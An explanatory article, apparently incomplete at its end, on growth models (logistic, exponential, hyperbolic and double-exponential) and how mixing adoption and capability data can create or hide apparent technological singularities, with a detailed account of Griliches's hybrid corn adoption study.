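# Logistic adoption curves, hyper-exponential capability curves and claims about a technological singularity

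## Adoption, capability and the curves that describe them

A technological singularity is a supposed transformation of society by runaway technical progress. Arguments that one is near, and arguments that it cannot happen, usually extend a curve of past growth into the future. Some of these curves are adoption curves (or diffusion curves), which show the number or share of possible users who have taken up a technology over time. Others are capability curves, which show the best performance, or performance per dollar, that a technology has reached over time. Adoption and capability can follow different curves, even for a single kind of machine.

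The share of American households with a computer rose from 8.2% in 1984 to 51.0% in 2000 and 61.8% in 2003, about seven and a half times the 1984 share, according to the Census Bureau figures in Infoplease's *U.S. Households with Computers and Internet Use, 1984–2014*. On capability, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates the cost of standard computations on 253 devices, beginning with arithmetic by hand. By its median estimates, machines from 2000–2006 gave about 345,000 times as much computing per dollar as machines from the 1980s.

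The household share cannot pass 100%, a limit known before any data are collected. How close it has come depends on the survey and on which devices are counted. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* gives 79% for 2015 from one survey and 89% for 2016 from another. For 2021, the bureau's 2024 report of the same title gives 95% including smartphones and tablets, and 81% for desktops and laptops alone.

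Computing per dollar has no such limit built into its definition. Physics or economics may well impose one, but a slowdown alone is not enough to show that. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, fitted separate trends to the price of computation on ordinary processors for 2000–2005, 2005–2015 and 2015–2022. Their average rates imply that the computing a dollar buys doubled every 1.5 years in the first period, every 3.4 in the second and about every 21 in the third. (The last figure depends heavily on one of four benchmarks, on which costs rose; without it the doubling takes about 8 years.) They also found a slowdown on graphics processors, which run much of AI, but only to a doubling every 3.7 years. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 doubled every 1.7 years, with hardly any gain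 before mid-2024 and a burst after it. The benchmarks differ too much to join these series into one. Still, a forecaster who saw only the ordinary processors might have announced a ceiling for computing as a whole, which the data on the other chips do not support.

### Four curves and their doubling times

Here x is the quantity and t is time in years. The growth rate is the increase in x per year divided by x. The doubling time is the time x would take to double at its current growth rate, and it equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by that rate.

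Exponential growth has a constant growth rate r. With x₀ as the starting value:

dx/dt = rx, which gives x = x₀e^(rt)

The doubling time never changes. At r = 0.5 it is 1.4 years, whether x is five or five billion.

A logistic curve begins in much the same way, but its growth rate falls in proportion to how close x is to a ceiling K:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), which gives x = K / [1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e^(−rt)]

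For an adoption curve, x is the number of people who have the technology and K − x is the number who could still adopt it. Many adoption series fit the equation well, and hybrid corn is the classic case. The doubling time is close to 0.693/r at the bottom of the curve and twice that at half the ceiling, the inflection point where growth begins to slow. After that point, the doubling time keeps rising without limit, but it is only hypothetical because x can no longer double.

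Growth is superexponential (or hyper-exponential) when the growth rate itself rises, so that doubling times shrink. Some long records of computer performance look like this. One form is double exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises exponentially:

x = x₀ exp[c(e^(bt) − 1)]

Here the growth rate at time t is bc·e^(bt). The doubling time halves every 0.693/b years and never gets to zero, so x becomes enormous but stays finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth does not stay finite. In its simplest form it is:

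x = C/(T − t)

As t approaches the date T, the denominator goes to zero and x goes to infinity. T is the finite-time singularity.

Which of the two superexponential forms a model produces can depend on a single assumption. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg describes a model by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in which the growth rate of world knowledge is proportional to existing knowledge multiplied by computing resources. Kurzweil assumes that the resources grow exponentially on their own, so knowledge follows a double exponential. Sandberg finds it unclear why the resources should not also depend on knowledge, since a more knowledgeable economy can pay for more computers. If the resources are directly proportional to knowledge, the growth rate is proportional to knowledge squared, and knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date.

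### One equation, three outcomes

A single growth equation covers most of this ground:

dx/dt = kx^a

The constant k scales the growth rate, and the exponent a measures how strongly x feeds back on its own growth. The proportional growth rate, kx^(a−1), falls as x increases if a is below 1, stays constant if a equals 1 and rises if a is above 1.

If a is below 1, the growth rate falls as x rises, so growth is slower than exponential and the doubling time keeps lengthening, but x has no ceiling. It rises linearly when a = 0 and eventually as the cube of time when a = 2/3. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only as t³, so anything that needs space in proportion to its size must eventually grow more slowly than an exponential. Readers of a slowing curve often miss that such growth need not flatten out.

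If a = 1, the equation is the exponential one, with k in the place of r.

If a is above 1, x becomes infinite at a finite date. The case a = 2 is the easiest to follow. Divide both sides of dx/dt = kx² by x², and the equation then states that 1/x falls by k every year. A quantity that falls by a fixed amount each year hits zero, and 1/x does so at T = 1/(kx₀). At that date x is infinite. Before it, x = 1/[k(T − t)], the growth rate is 1/(T − t), and therefore:

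doubling time = 0.693(T − t)

This doubling time falls in a straight line and reaches zero at T. Ten years before the singularity it is 6.9 years, and one year before, it is about eight months. x actually doubles sooner, in half the remaining time, because its growth rate keeps rising. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on adds up to one.

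For any a, the doubling time follows a straight line, changing by 0.693(1 − a) years per year. It rises when a is below 1, stays constant when a is 1, and falls to zero when a is above 1. When a is above 1, the singularity is 1/[(a − 1)g] years away, where g is the present growth rate. If g is 0.5 a year, the singularity is two years away for a = 2, twenty for a = 1.1 and two hundred for a = 1.01. A small error in the exponent a can therefore move the date by generations, and an error that moves a across 1 creates or removes the singularity.

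Some equations between a = 1 and any larger a produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. Sandberg takes an example from the roboticist Hans Moravec. If dx/dt = (1 + log x)x and x starts at 1, the solution is a double exponential, x = exp(e^t − 1), which is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, the solution becomes x = exp(tan t), which is infinite at t = 1.57. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls faster-than-exponential growth without a vertical asymptote an important but neglected class. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes hyperbolic growth as growth whose rate increases with the quantity that grows, but this is also true of Moravec's double exponential. Because the double exponential also has shrinking doubling times, they do not by themselves establish that a singularity lies ahead.

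### How alike the curves look early on

Suppose a quantity starts at 5 and grows at a continuous rate of about 50% a year (r = 0.5). The table shows its growth under four assumptions: a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, an exponential, the growth equation with a = 1.1, and a double exponential whose growth rate starts at 0.5 and itself grows at a rate of 0.1 a year.

| Years from now | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic (a = 1.1) | Double exponential |
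|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 39 | 61 | 89 | 128 |
| 10 | 89 | 742 | 5,120 | about 27,000 |
| 20 | 99.9 | about 110,000 | infinite | about 370 trillion |

After one year the highest value is only about 6% above the lowest, a difference that measurement error of a few per cent would hide. After ten years the logistic curve has nearly reached its ceiling, and the exponential is eight times as high. In the last two columns, the double exponential is well ahead of the hyperbolic curve at year ten, although only the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in finite time. We therefore can't tell from the size of a value whether a singularity is coming.

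Early data also don't show where a ceiling is. Raising the logistic ceiling from 100 to 1,000 changes the value after one year only from 8.0 to 8.2. This hardly matters for household computers, because a percentage of households can't exceed 100. It matters a great deal for a capability curve, because someone who fits a logistic curve well before the inflection point has to get the ceiling from somewhere other than the data, and someone who fits an exponential has assumed that there is no ceiling. Sandberg raises a related worry about biased model selection, which is that people inclined to believe in a particular type of singularity are more likely to try models that contain it.

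### Mathematical and technological singularities

A finite-time singularity is a feature of an equation. A technological singularity is a supposed event in history, and the common word makes the two easy to confuse. When the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in history, by Stanislaw Ulam's account of 1958, he meant a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Sandberg found nine meanings of the term in the literature:

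- accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster;
- self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology;
- intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter in a strong feedback loop;
- the emergence of superintelligence, that is, of minds well beyond the human level;
- prediction horizon: the future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge;
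- phase transition: society or life shifts to a new form of organisation;
- complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings rising payoffs and rising instability, until a crisis;
- inflection point: growth is logistic, and the singularity is the moment when it turns from speeding up to slowing down;
- infinite progress: the rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time.

Only infinite progress requires a mathematical singularity, and Sandberg says few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. Superintelligence does not require progress to accelerate. Sandberg formalises a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises along a straight line while human intelligence stays constant. Machine intelligence remains far below the human range for a long time, and observers barely notice its progress. It then crosses that range quickly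 and keeps rising.

Someone who uses "singularity" in the inflection-point sense can agree with sceptics that growth must level off. If the stock of useful facts about nature is finite and the remaining ones get harder to find, knowledge follows a logistic curve. The singularity is the midpoint of that curve, which Sandberg describes as a historically very brief passage from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one. In the accelerating-change sense, the same levelling-off would count against a singularity.

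Current usage is looser still. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, observes that AI executives used "singularity" differently in 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that we are now in the singularity, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its foothills. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, refers to its early stages. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley uses the word for a turning point when AI drives change faster than people can keep up. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* calls it "an inflection point", which in the mathematical sense would mean that progress had just begun to slow. None of these claims is about a quantity becoming infinite, so a proof that some quantity stays finite does not show whether they are right or wrong.

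Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led critics to assume a mathematical singularity must be involved and to ignore the whole idea as "unphysical". The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen make a more careful version of that objection. They applied the growth equation to knowledge and set two conditions. Knowledge must not become infinite in finite time, which excludes values of a above 1, and it must not start from zero at a finite date in the past, which excludes values below 1, so only exponential growth is left. Kurzweil himself tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential because he found infinite information so unlikely.

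Sandberg answers that a model of knowledge need not hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which physicists treat as points where the theories stop applying, but they still use the theories to calculate orbits. A hyperbolic equation may likewise describe several decades accurately and fail near its singularity. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, similarly interpret the singularity in their fitted model as a transition to qualitatively new behaviour that the finite size of the real system would smooth out.

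This defence seems right, but if the equation must fail before T, then T is not the date of any event that the equation describes. Enthusiasts for particular dates tend not to accept this. A good hyperbolic fit with T in 2050 is a reason to expect the present pattern of growth to break before 2050, possibly through a slowdown.

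## How mixing the two measures creates or hides a singularity

Combining adoption and capability in one data series can introduce a finite-time singularity into a forecast before anyone chooses an equation. The series' doubling times may shrink towards zero, or lengthen as if a ceiling were near, even while capability itself grows at a constant rate.

Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, touched on the problem in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation* (2008), a talk at the Santa Fe Institute. He distinguished technical capability from diffusion and measured capability as output per unit of input, such as watts per kilogram or bits per second per dollar. Most researchers had concentrated on diffusion, and Magee thought they had good reasons. He quoted the technology researcher Arnulf Grübler, who held that an invention has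 no noticeable effect on the economy until people adopt it. But Magee asked whether this emphasis had led researchers to neglect capability, or had at least caused "confusion in formalism".

He left that as a question, though an example later in the talk shows how large an error such confusion could cause. Magee reports that a logistic curve, the usual choice for diffusion, levels off below 10,000 when fitted to Gordon Moore's original data on computer chips. By the time of the talk, the actual figure was about a billion, at least 100,000 times higher. From this and more than 40 other long series, he concluded that capability follows "noisy" exponentials rather than logistic curves. The chip example can't establish this by itself. Early data don't show where a ceiling is, so the failure of this fit doesn't rule one out.

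*The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2022) lists a 2011 paper on singularities by Magee and Devezas among the contributions to the debate over Kurzweil's predictions. Simple algebra and made-up numbers are enough to show how mixing the two measures distorts a curve.

### Adding a fast series to a slow one

Suppose an established technology produces 100 units a year and its output grows at 2%. A new technology produces one unit, growing at 30%. Total output after t years is:

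x = 100e^(0.02t) + e^(0.3t)

Both parts are exponential, and neither ever becomes infinite. Yet the doubling time of the total is about 30 years at the start, 12 years after a decade and 3 years after two decades. Falling doubling times are a popular sign of a singularity. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), for instance, plots the doubling times of the world economy and takes the point where they reach zero as the date at which growth becomes infinite. Someone who does the same here, with a straight line through the values for years 10 and 20, gets a singularity shortly before year 24. (A line through years 0 and 10 puts it in year 16, which should have been a warning.)

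Nothing special happens in year 24. The doubling time is then 2.6 years, and it keeps falling gradually towards a lower limit of 2.3 years, the doubling time of the new technology alone.

The acceleration comes from a change in the mix. The growth rate of a total is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares of the total. As the faster part takes a larger share, the average moves towards its rate. For any sum of positive exponentials, the total's growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of the parts' growth rates, with the same weights. This variance is positive whenever the parts grow at different rates, so such a sum always looks superexponential.

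With two parts the pattern is simpler still. If w is the new technology's share of output, then:

growth rate of the total = 0.02 + 0.28w, where w = 1 / [1 + 100e^(−0.28t)]

Because the share w follows a logistic curve, the growth rate climbs along an S-curve from about 2% to 30%. It climbs fastest in year 16, when the two technologies produce equal amounts. A forecaster whose data stop during the steep part of the climb cannot tell from them that the growth rate will level off.

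In this case, the new technology eventually runs out of customers. Its output starts at one unit and grows at almost the same initial rate, but follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 units. The table gives the doubling time of total output in years.

| Year | New technology keeps growing | New technology levels off at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
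| 24 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 40 |

For two decades the columns hardly differ, and the straight line through years 10 and 20 again reaches zero near year 24. With the ceiling in place, the growth rate of the total peaks midway through year 23, so the predicted singularity falls at almost the same time as growth starts to slow. The match is partly luck, because a different ceiling would shift the peak, but a forecaster who extends the line makes the same mistake wherever the peak falls.

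Real series can have this structure. Sandberg reports that the economist Robin Hanson found that a sum of four exponentials described the long history of world output better than a hyperbola did. In Hanson's account, the growth rate levels off within each era while output continues to grow. Another era with a still higher growth rate may follow, but the doubling times of past eras do not imply a date at which output becomes infinite.

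### Turning a cost upside down

Suppose the cost of making some product falls from $100 by a fixed $10 a year. Output per dollar is then:

1 / (100 − 10t)

A dollar buys twice as much in year 5 as at the start, ten times as much in year 9 and an infinite amount in year 10. This is the hyperbolic curve for a = 2, with its singularity at T = 10. The fall in cost doesn't accelerate, since engineers cut $10 every year. But $10 is a tenth of the initial $100 and half of the cost when only $20 is left, so the percentage cut keeps growing.

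The singularity is the point where the product costs nothing, and a year later the same line would put its cost below zero. Even a small minimum cost removes the singularity. If materials and energy always cost at least $5, output per dollar stops at 20 times its starting value. There is also no singularity if the cost falls by 10% a year instead of $10 a year, because output per dollar then grows exponentially forever. The two patterns are hard to tell apart in early data. Both give $90 after one year, but the fixed cut gives $50 after five years and $10 after nine, while the percentage cut gives $59 and $39.

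Any measure with a shrinking quantity in its denominator can behave like this, including frequencies and the ratios of output to input that Magee prefers. Grinin and colleagues measure technological progress as the number of major transitions per unit of time, and they fit a hyperbola that becomes infinite early in the 22nd century. Transitions per year are the reciprocal of years per transition, so the same curve can be described as a wait between transitions that falls in a straight line to zero, which sounds much less like an explosion. Grinin and colleagues suggest that a singularity can mark the point at which the accelerating process is exhausted.

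Choices other than the one between a quantity and its reciprocal can also move a singularity's date. Principia Cybernetica Web, a website on systems theory and philosophy, points out that using a different variable or range of data may change the date at which the curve reaches infinity, or leave no such date. For example, *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* lists singularity dates that include 2026, extrapolated from world population, and 2052, give or take ten years, from a mixture of population, economic and financial series.

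A reciprocal is still a legitimate measure. Buyers care how much a dollar buys, and if a cost falls by a fixed amount each year for several years, the amount a dollar buys grows faster and faster during those years. The mistake is to treat the last stretch of the line, where the cost reaches zero, as equally well supported. An easy check is to plot the denominator on its own and ask whether it could plausibly reach zero.

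### Multiplying performance by users

Many totals are products. The computing done by all the owners of some device, for example, is the average computing per owner multiplied by the number of owners. In a product the growth rates add:

growth rate of the total = growth rate of capability per user + growth rate of users

Let capability per user grow at a steady 20% a year, which is a doubling every 3.5 years. Let the number of users follow a logistic curve that starts at 1% of its ceiling, with r = 0.5. The total then goes through these stages:

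| Year | Users, as share of ceiling | Growth rate of users | Growth rate of total | Doubling time of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 49.5% | 69.5% | 1.0 years |
| 9.2 | 50% | 25% | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 13.6 | 90% | 5% | 25% | 2.8 years |
| 18.4 | 99% | 0.5% | 20.5% | 3.4 years |

A forecaster who mistakes the total for capability will make two errors. At first, capability seems to double every year, a pace that would multiply the total about 350,000-fold by year 18.4. The total actually grows about 4,000-fold by then, with better performance contributing a factor of only 40 and new users the rest. Later, the total's doubling time more than triples, and the forecaster may conclude that the technology is reaching its limits, even though capability per user has grown at 20% a year throughout.

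Hilbert (2014) separated the two factors in real data, in *How Much of the Global Information and Communication Explosion Is Driven by More …?* Between 1986 and 2007, better hardware and software contributed two to six times as much to the growth of the world's information and communication capacity as additional devices did. The number of devices seemed to be approaching saturation. Most of the growth in this period was therefore in capability, which a count of devices would have missed. The ratio varied too widely for one standard correction to apply to every total.

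Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, depends on a product of this kind. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument from two main figures. One is the computation that a thousand dollars will buy, about 10^17 operations a second by the early 2030s. The other is annual spending on computation, which was already above $100 billion when Kurzweil wrote and which he expected to rise. The first figure is a capability curve. The second depends on how many people and firms buy computers and how much they spend, and it can't outgrow the economy for long. If computation per dollar doubled every year, a tenfold increase in spending would make total computation cross any given threshold 3.3 years earlier, even if the machines improved no faster.

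The total can matter, since a thousand ordinary computers may do more for an economy, or more damage, than a single excellent one. But measuring capability requires removing the effect of the number of users, and dividing by that number gives only an average. Late adopters often buy cheaper devices or use them less, so the average can stall while the best available performance, which a capability curve shows, continues to rise.

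### Scores that stop at 100%

Tests with a fixed list of problems create a ceiling of their own. Suppose a machine's capability doubles every year, and each doubling also doubles its odds on the test, meaning the ratio of solved problems to unsolved ones. If it scores 3% in year 0, its later scores are:

- 11% in year 2
- 33% in year 4
- 67% in year 6
- 89% in year 8
- 97% in year 10
- 99% in year 12

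Capability quadruples in each of these two-year steps, while the score rises by 8, 22, 33, 22, 8 and 2 percentage points. Someone who watched only the score would report a breakthrough around year 5 and stagnation by year 12. The scores lie exactly on a logistic curve, largely because the score, like the share of households with a computer, is a fraction of a fixed list and so has a ceiling.

The test would also hide a real singularity. Suppose capability follows the hyperbola 1/(T − t), and the odds of solving a problem equal capability. The score is then 10% nine years before the singularity, 20% four years before, 50% one year before and 100% at T, when capability becomes infinite. But a finite capability of 1,000 would already score 99.9% on average, and would usually get a perfect score on a test with a hundred problems.

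Converting scores back into odds undoes the S-curve only if the assumed relation between capability and odds holds, and a test with a cluster of very hard problems would break it. The conversion also becomes unreliable near the top of the scale. On a test of 100 problems, 98 correct answers give odds of 49 and 99 give odds of 99, so one lucky answer looks like a doubling of capability. With all 100 correct, the odds are infinite. The denominator has vanished again, this time because no problems remain unsolved, and a finished test looks like a singularity. The sensible response is to move to a harder test and find a way to put the old and new scores on a common scale.

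### Many S-curves in succession

Technologies replace one another, as tests do. Each technology may improve quickly, slow down and stop, while the envelope curve through the best values keeps rising because a better technology has taken over. *The dynamics of long-term growth* (Meyer and Vallee, 1975) applied this idea to long records of technology. According to Sandberg, it argued that growth in power, speed, manufacturing, typesetting and other fields had been superexponential and probably hyperbolic, and that this overall growth was made up of smaller logistic curves for individual technologies.

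Curves that each flatten out can add up to one that grows explosively, depending on how much higher each new ceiling is and how soon it arrives. The three timetables below assume that every technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the one before.

If a new technology arrives every ten years, the envelope rises tenfold each decade. This is ordinary exponential growth in steps, with a doubling time of three years.

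Suppose instead that the waits shrink as ten years divided by one, two, three, four and so on, so the first four are 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 years. Their sum grows slowly but without limit, so the envelope stays finite at every date and approximates a double exponential.

Finally, if each wait is 80% of the last (10 years, then 8, then 6.4, and so on), all the waits add up to 50 years. Infinitely many technologies arrive before year 50, and the envelope is hyperbolic, with an exponent a of about 1.1 in the growth equation.

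The finite timetable is faster at first. Its first ten waits take 29 years in total, whereas the first ten waits of the hyperbolic timetable, which leads to a singularity, take 45. A short list of past technologies is therefore little help in deciding between them. The thirtieth wait of the hyperbolic timetable lasts less than six days, and engineers would have to invent, build and exhaust an entire technology in that time. Sandberg notes that Meyer and Vallee did not think infinite growth was feasible, and that they expected the hyperbolic phase to end through "soft regulation" or a catastrophe.

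Sandberg describes a model of city growth with a similar mechanism. A city with increasing returns grows faster and faster until it runs short of resources, and then needs an innovation to raise the limit and avoid collapse. Each cycle starts from a larger city, so the next innovation has to come sooner. Average growth is superexponential as long as strong enough innovations keep arriving, but the researchers who built the model did not believe it could reach its singularity. Kurzweil gives a more optimistic version, in which one approach to a problem uses up its potential and a new one takes over.

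All these models assume a supply of new technologies, and sometimes that supply stops early. *Carrying capacity* (Meyer and Ausubel, 1999) studies logistic growth towards a ceiling that itself rises along an S-curve as inventions spread. For the populations of England and Japan, two pulses of growth with one change of limit between them appeared to fit. A single logistic curve fitted to the first pulse would have put the ceiling too low. But the ceiling moved only once, and an envelope made of two S-curves is still bounded. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) likewise models the development of AI as a series of logistic waves, and forecasts from such models depend above all on whether another wave will follow.

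### What an adoption curve leaves open

*Against the singularity hypothesis* breaks a claim about runaway progress into three parts: a quantity, the prediction that its growth will accelerate, and the prediction that this acceleration will bring about a discontinuity in human history. If the quantity is capability, a logistic curve for the number of users doesn't measure it. The same adoption curve is compatible with devices that never improve, improve exponentially or improve hyperbolically.

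Ord's table of growth laws shows what the answer does depend on, at least in simple models. He writes the growth of a capability A as a function of A itself and asks which functions lead to a singularity. The number of users does not appear. (Adoption can affect capability indirectly, for instance when customers' payments fund research, but a forecaster then has to model that link and can't read it off the adoption curve.)

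Modest growth so far doesn't by itself rule out a later singularity either. If dA/dt = e^A and A starts at zero, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. Yet A has reached only 4.6 when 1% of that time is left, and 13.8 when a millionth is left. Ord notes that this kind of growth lags behind every hyperbola until the final instant. It is an extreme case, and no known technology follows it.

Evidence for a ceiling on capability has to come from the technology itself, and Magee suggests what it might look like. Some devices perform better per dollar when engineers make them larger, but they run into earthly limits, which Magee illustrates with an imagined wind turbine ten kilometres high. A trillionfold improvement is not feasible by making devices larger. Devices that get better as they shrink, such as the components of computer chips, may have much more room to improve, though Magee still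 lists the limits of capability among the questions for further research.

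## Hybrid corn and other adoption curves

The classic study of an adoption curve covers hybrid corn in the United States, where adoption later exceeded many of the fitted ceilings. This happened even though adoption curves ought to be the easy case for forecasters, since a share can't exceed 100%.

Breeders make hybrid corn by inbreeding separate lines for several years and then crossing them. The crosses can yield much more than the open-pollinated corn that farmers grew before, but farmers have to buy new seed every year, because seed saved from a hybrid crop does poorly. Hybrids covered about 0.1% of US corn acreage in 1933 and 96% in 1960.

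### Three numbers for each state

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, an economics dissertation at the University of Chicago, studied the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in each state and year. State statisticians had estimated these percentages from questionnaires mailed to farmers. The data covered 31 states, which grew almost all of the country's corn, and 132 smaller districts within them. To each series he fitted a logistic curve:

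P = K / [1 + e^(−(a + bt))]

P is the hybrid percentage, K the ceiling and b the growth rate at the bottom of the curve (the r of the earlier equations), while a shifts the curve along the time axis. Rearranged, the equation becomes a straight line:

log[P/(K − P)] = a + bt

Griliches chose each ceiling, K, by eye, plotting the series on special graph paper and varying K until the points lay roughly on a line. He then dropped the values below 5% and above 95% of the ceiling, which left 6 to 16 observations per state, and fitted the line by least squares. The fitted lines accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in the transformed data. He advised readers to treat these figures with caution, because the transformation gives less weight to deviations in the middle of the curve and he had excluded the extreme values. The figures are also weak evidence for the ceilings, because he had picked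 each ceiling to make the line straight.

Three numbers describe each state's adoption curve: an origin (the date when hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling), a slope b and a ceiling K. The table gives them for an early, an intermediate and a late adopter. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.39/b years.

| | Iowa | Kentucky | Alabama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1935.7 | 1940.1 | 1947.8 |
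| Slope | 1.02 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | 4.3 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Ceiling | 100% | 90% | 80% |

The actual hybrid share in Iowa was 6% in 1935 and 90% in 1940. The fitted curve gives 5% and 90%.

### Profit as the explanation

Griliches wanted to know why the three numbers differed so much from place to place, and he answered with profit in each case.

Griliches attributed the date of origin in each area to the companies that sold seed. A hybrid bred for Iowa would not necessarily grow well in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and Griliches called hybrid corn the invention of "a method of inventing". Southern farmers could hardly have adopted hybrids before the mid-1940s, because they had no satisfactory ones. Seed companies went first to places with a lot of corn per square mile of farmland, where sales would be largest and cheapest to make.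 This would explain why commercial production took off in the Corn Belt, although the key research had been done in New York and Connecticut. Across states, the correlation between corn density and the date of origin was only −0.44. It strengthened to −0.82 when Griliches grouped districts by their year of entry, but averaging within groups removes local variation, so the second figure overstates the support for his theory. He conceded that the numbers might not be conclusive and relied partly on what seed company executives had told him.

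The slopes depended on how much farmers gained by switching. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than open-pollinated corn almost everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre where yields were already high. Larger gains gave farmers more reason to switch and were easier to notice. The yield before hybrids and the corn acreage per farm together explained about two-thirds of the variation in slopes among states, after an adjustment for the states' different ceilings.

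The same two measures explained about 70% of the variation in ceilings among states. Every farmer profited from switching where the average gain was large, but some would have lost money where it was small, and Griliches expected those farmers to keep the old seed permanently. Many farmers in marginal areas grew corn only for their families and a few animals, so they had no use for a bigger harvest.

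Between 1935 and 1940, the hybrid share of Iowa's corn grew fifteenfold, while hybrid corn yielded perhaps a fifth more per acre than the old kind. Better hybrids also kept replacing earlier ones, which the share does not reflect.

### What later data changed

Griliches knew that his ceilings could move. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he reported that the South was still heading for about 70 to 80%, and that the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had settled at 30 to 60%. Dixon's *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (1980) repeated the analysis with newer data and better statistical methods. By then, according to Meyers and Rhode's *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, adoption had passed Griliches's ceilings and come close to 100% almost everywhere. The 80% ceiling he had fitted for Alabama was therefore too low, even though the fit to the data before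 1957 was excellent.

One possible reason is that hybrid seed became cheaper relative to open-pollinated seed. Meyers and Rhode found that it cost about 3.5 times as much in the late 1930s and about 1.8 times as much by the mid-1950s. Griliches left seed prices out because he thought they varied little between regions, but a falling price can make hybrids profitable for a farmer who would previously have lost money on them.

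Griliches's explanation of why Iowa adopted hybrid corn so quickly is also disputed. The economic historian Richard Sutch argues that farmers switched after they saw hybrids survive the drought of 1936, and that the Department of Agriculture promoted the seed heavily. The department's head, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company. Meyers and Rhode used yield records from Griliches's papers and from Iowa field trials to test whether hybrids tolerated heat better. They found that hybrids did so in Iowa between 1928 and 1942, but found no such advantage in other states. Drought may therefore have sped up adoption in Iowa without explaining the national pattern. The logistic fit can't show which explanation is right, because the same slope is compatible with both.

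Combining data from different places also distorts the slopes. Griliches pointed out that the sum of several logistic curves is usually not logistic, and a state whose districts start at different times appears to adopt more slowly than the districts themselves. Missouri's slope was 0.57, lower than the slopes of eight of its nine districts. Its three northern districts had slopes of about 1.15 or more, higher than the slope for Iowa as a whole.

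### Why adoption bends

Griliches did not derive the logistic curve from a theory of how farmers decide, and the economist Paul David later criticised him for this. Griliches called the curve a summary device, a little more sophisticated than an average. He did give reasons to expect some S-shaped curve. The supply of seed can grow exponentially, but the market for it can't outgrow the land planted with corn. Farmers also need time to convince themselves, and almost none planted their whole acreage with hybrids on the first try. If most farmers take a moderate time to decide and a few are very quick or very slow, the running total of adopters is S-shaped.

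There is also a purely mathematical reason. Suppose growth depends only on the level already reached, P, and is zero both when P is zero and when P reaches the ceiling, K. The simplest smooth formula for that growth is a multiple of P(K − P), which gives the logistic equation. A good logistic fit is therefore compatible with many different causes.

The economist Edwin Mansfield proposed imitation as the cause, in work presented in 1959 and published in 1961. In a model of this kind, a firm becomes more likely to buy a new machine as more of its competitors use it. If F is the share of firms that have adopted, the rate of new adoptions is proportional to F(1 − F). Adoptions are rare at first, when there are few firms to imitate, and at the end, when few firms are left to adopt. Mansfield studied diesel locomotives, continuous mining machines and other industrial equipment. According to Griliches's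 summary of the results, logistic curves described the data well, and the profitability of an innovation and the size of the investment it needed explained most of the differences in adoption speed.

Imitation alone can't begin, since with no adopters there is no one to copy. In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, added a second term:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p is the coefficient of innovation, the rate at which people adopt independently of others, and q is the coefficient of imitation, which multiplies the share of people who already have the product. Setting p = 0 gives the logistic equation. If q = 0, adoption is fastest at the start and slows from then on, so the curve has no S shape. If q is larger than p, new adoptions peak when F reaches 1/2 − p/(2q). For example, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, the peak comes after six years, at 46% of the eventual adopters. Adoption of a product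 that people learn about mainly from advertising can therefore slow while hardly anyone owns it.

Fisher and Pry's model of 1971 describes one technology replacing another. If f is the new technology's share of the market, then:

f/(1 − f) = e^(r(t − t₀))

The left side is the ratio of the new technology's share to the old one's. It grows exponentially, while the new technology's share follows a logistic curve and reaches one half at t₀. For that share to go from 10% to 90%, the ratio has to rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. The ratio has no upper limit, and it grows elevenfold as the share rises from 90% to 99%, although sales of the new technology in a constant market rise by only a tenth. A chart of the ratio therefore shows no slowdown even when the technology has few customers left to gain.

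### How far the pattern holds

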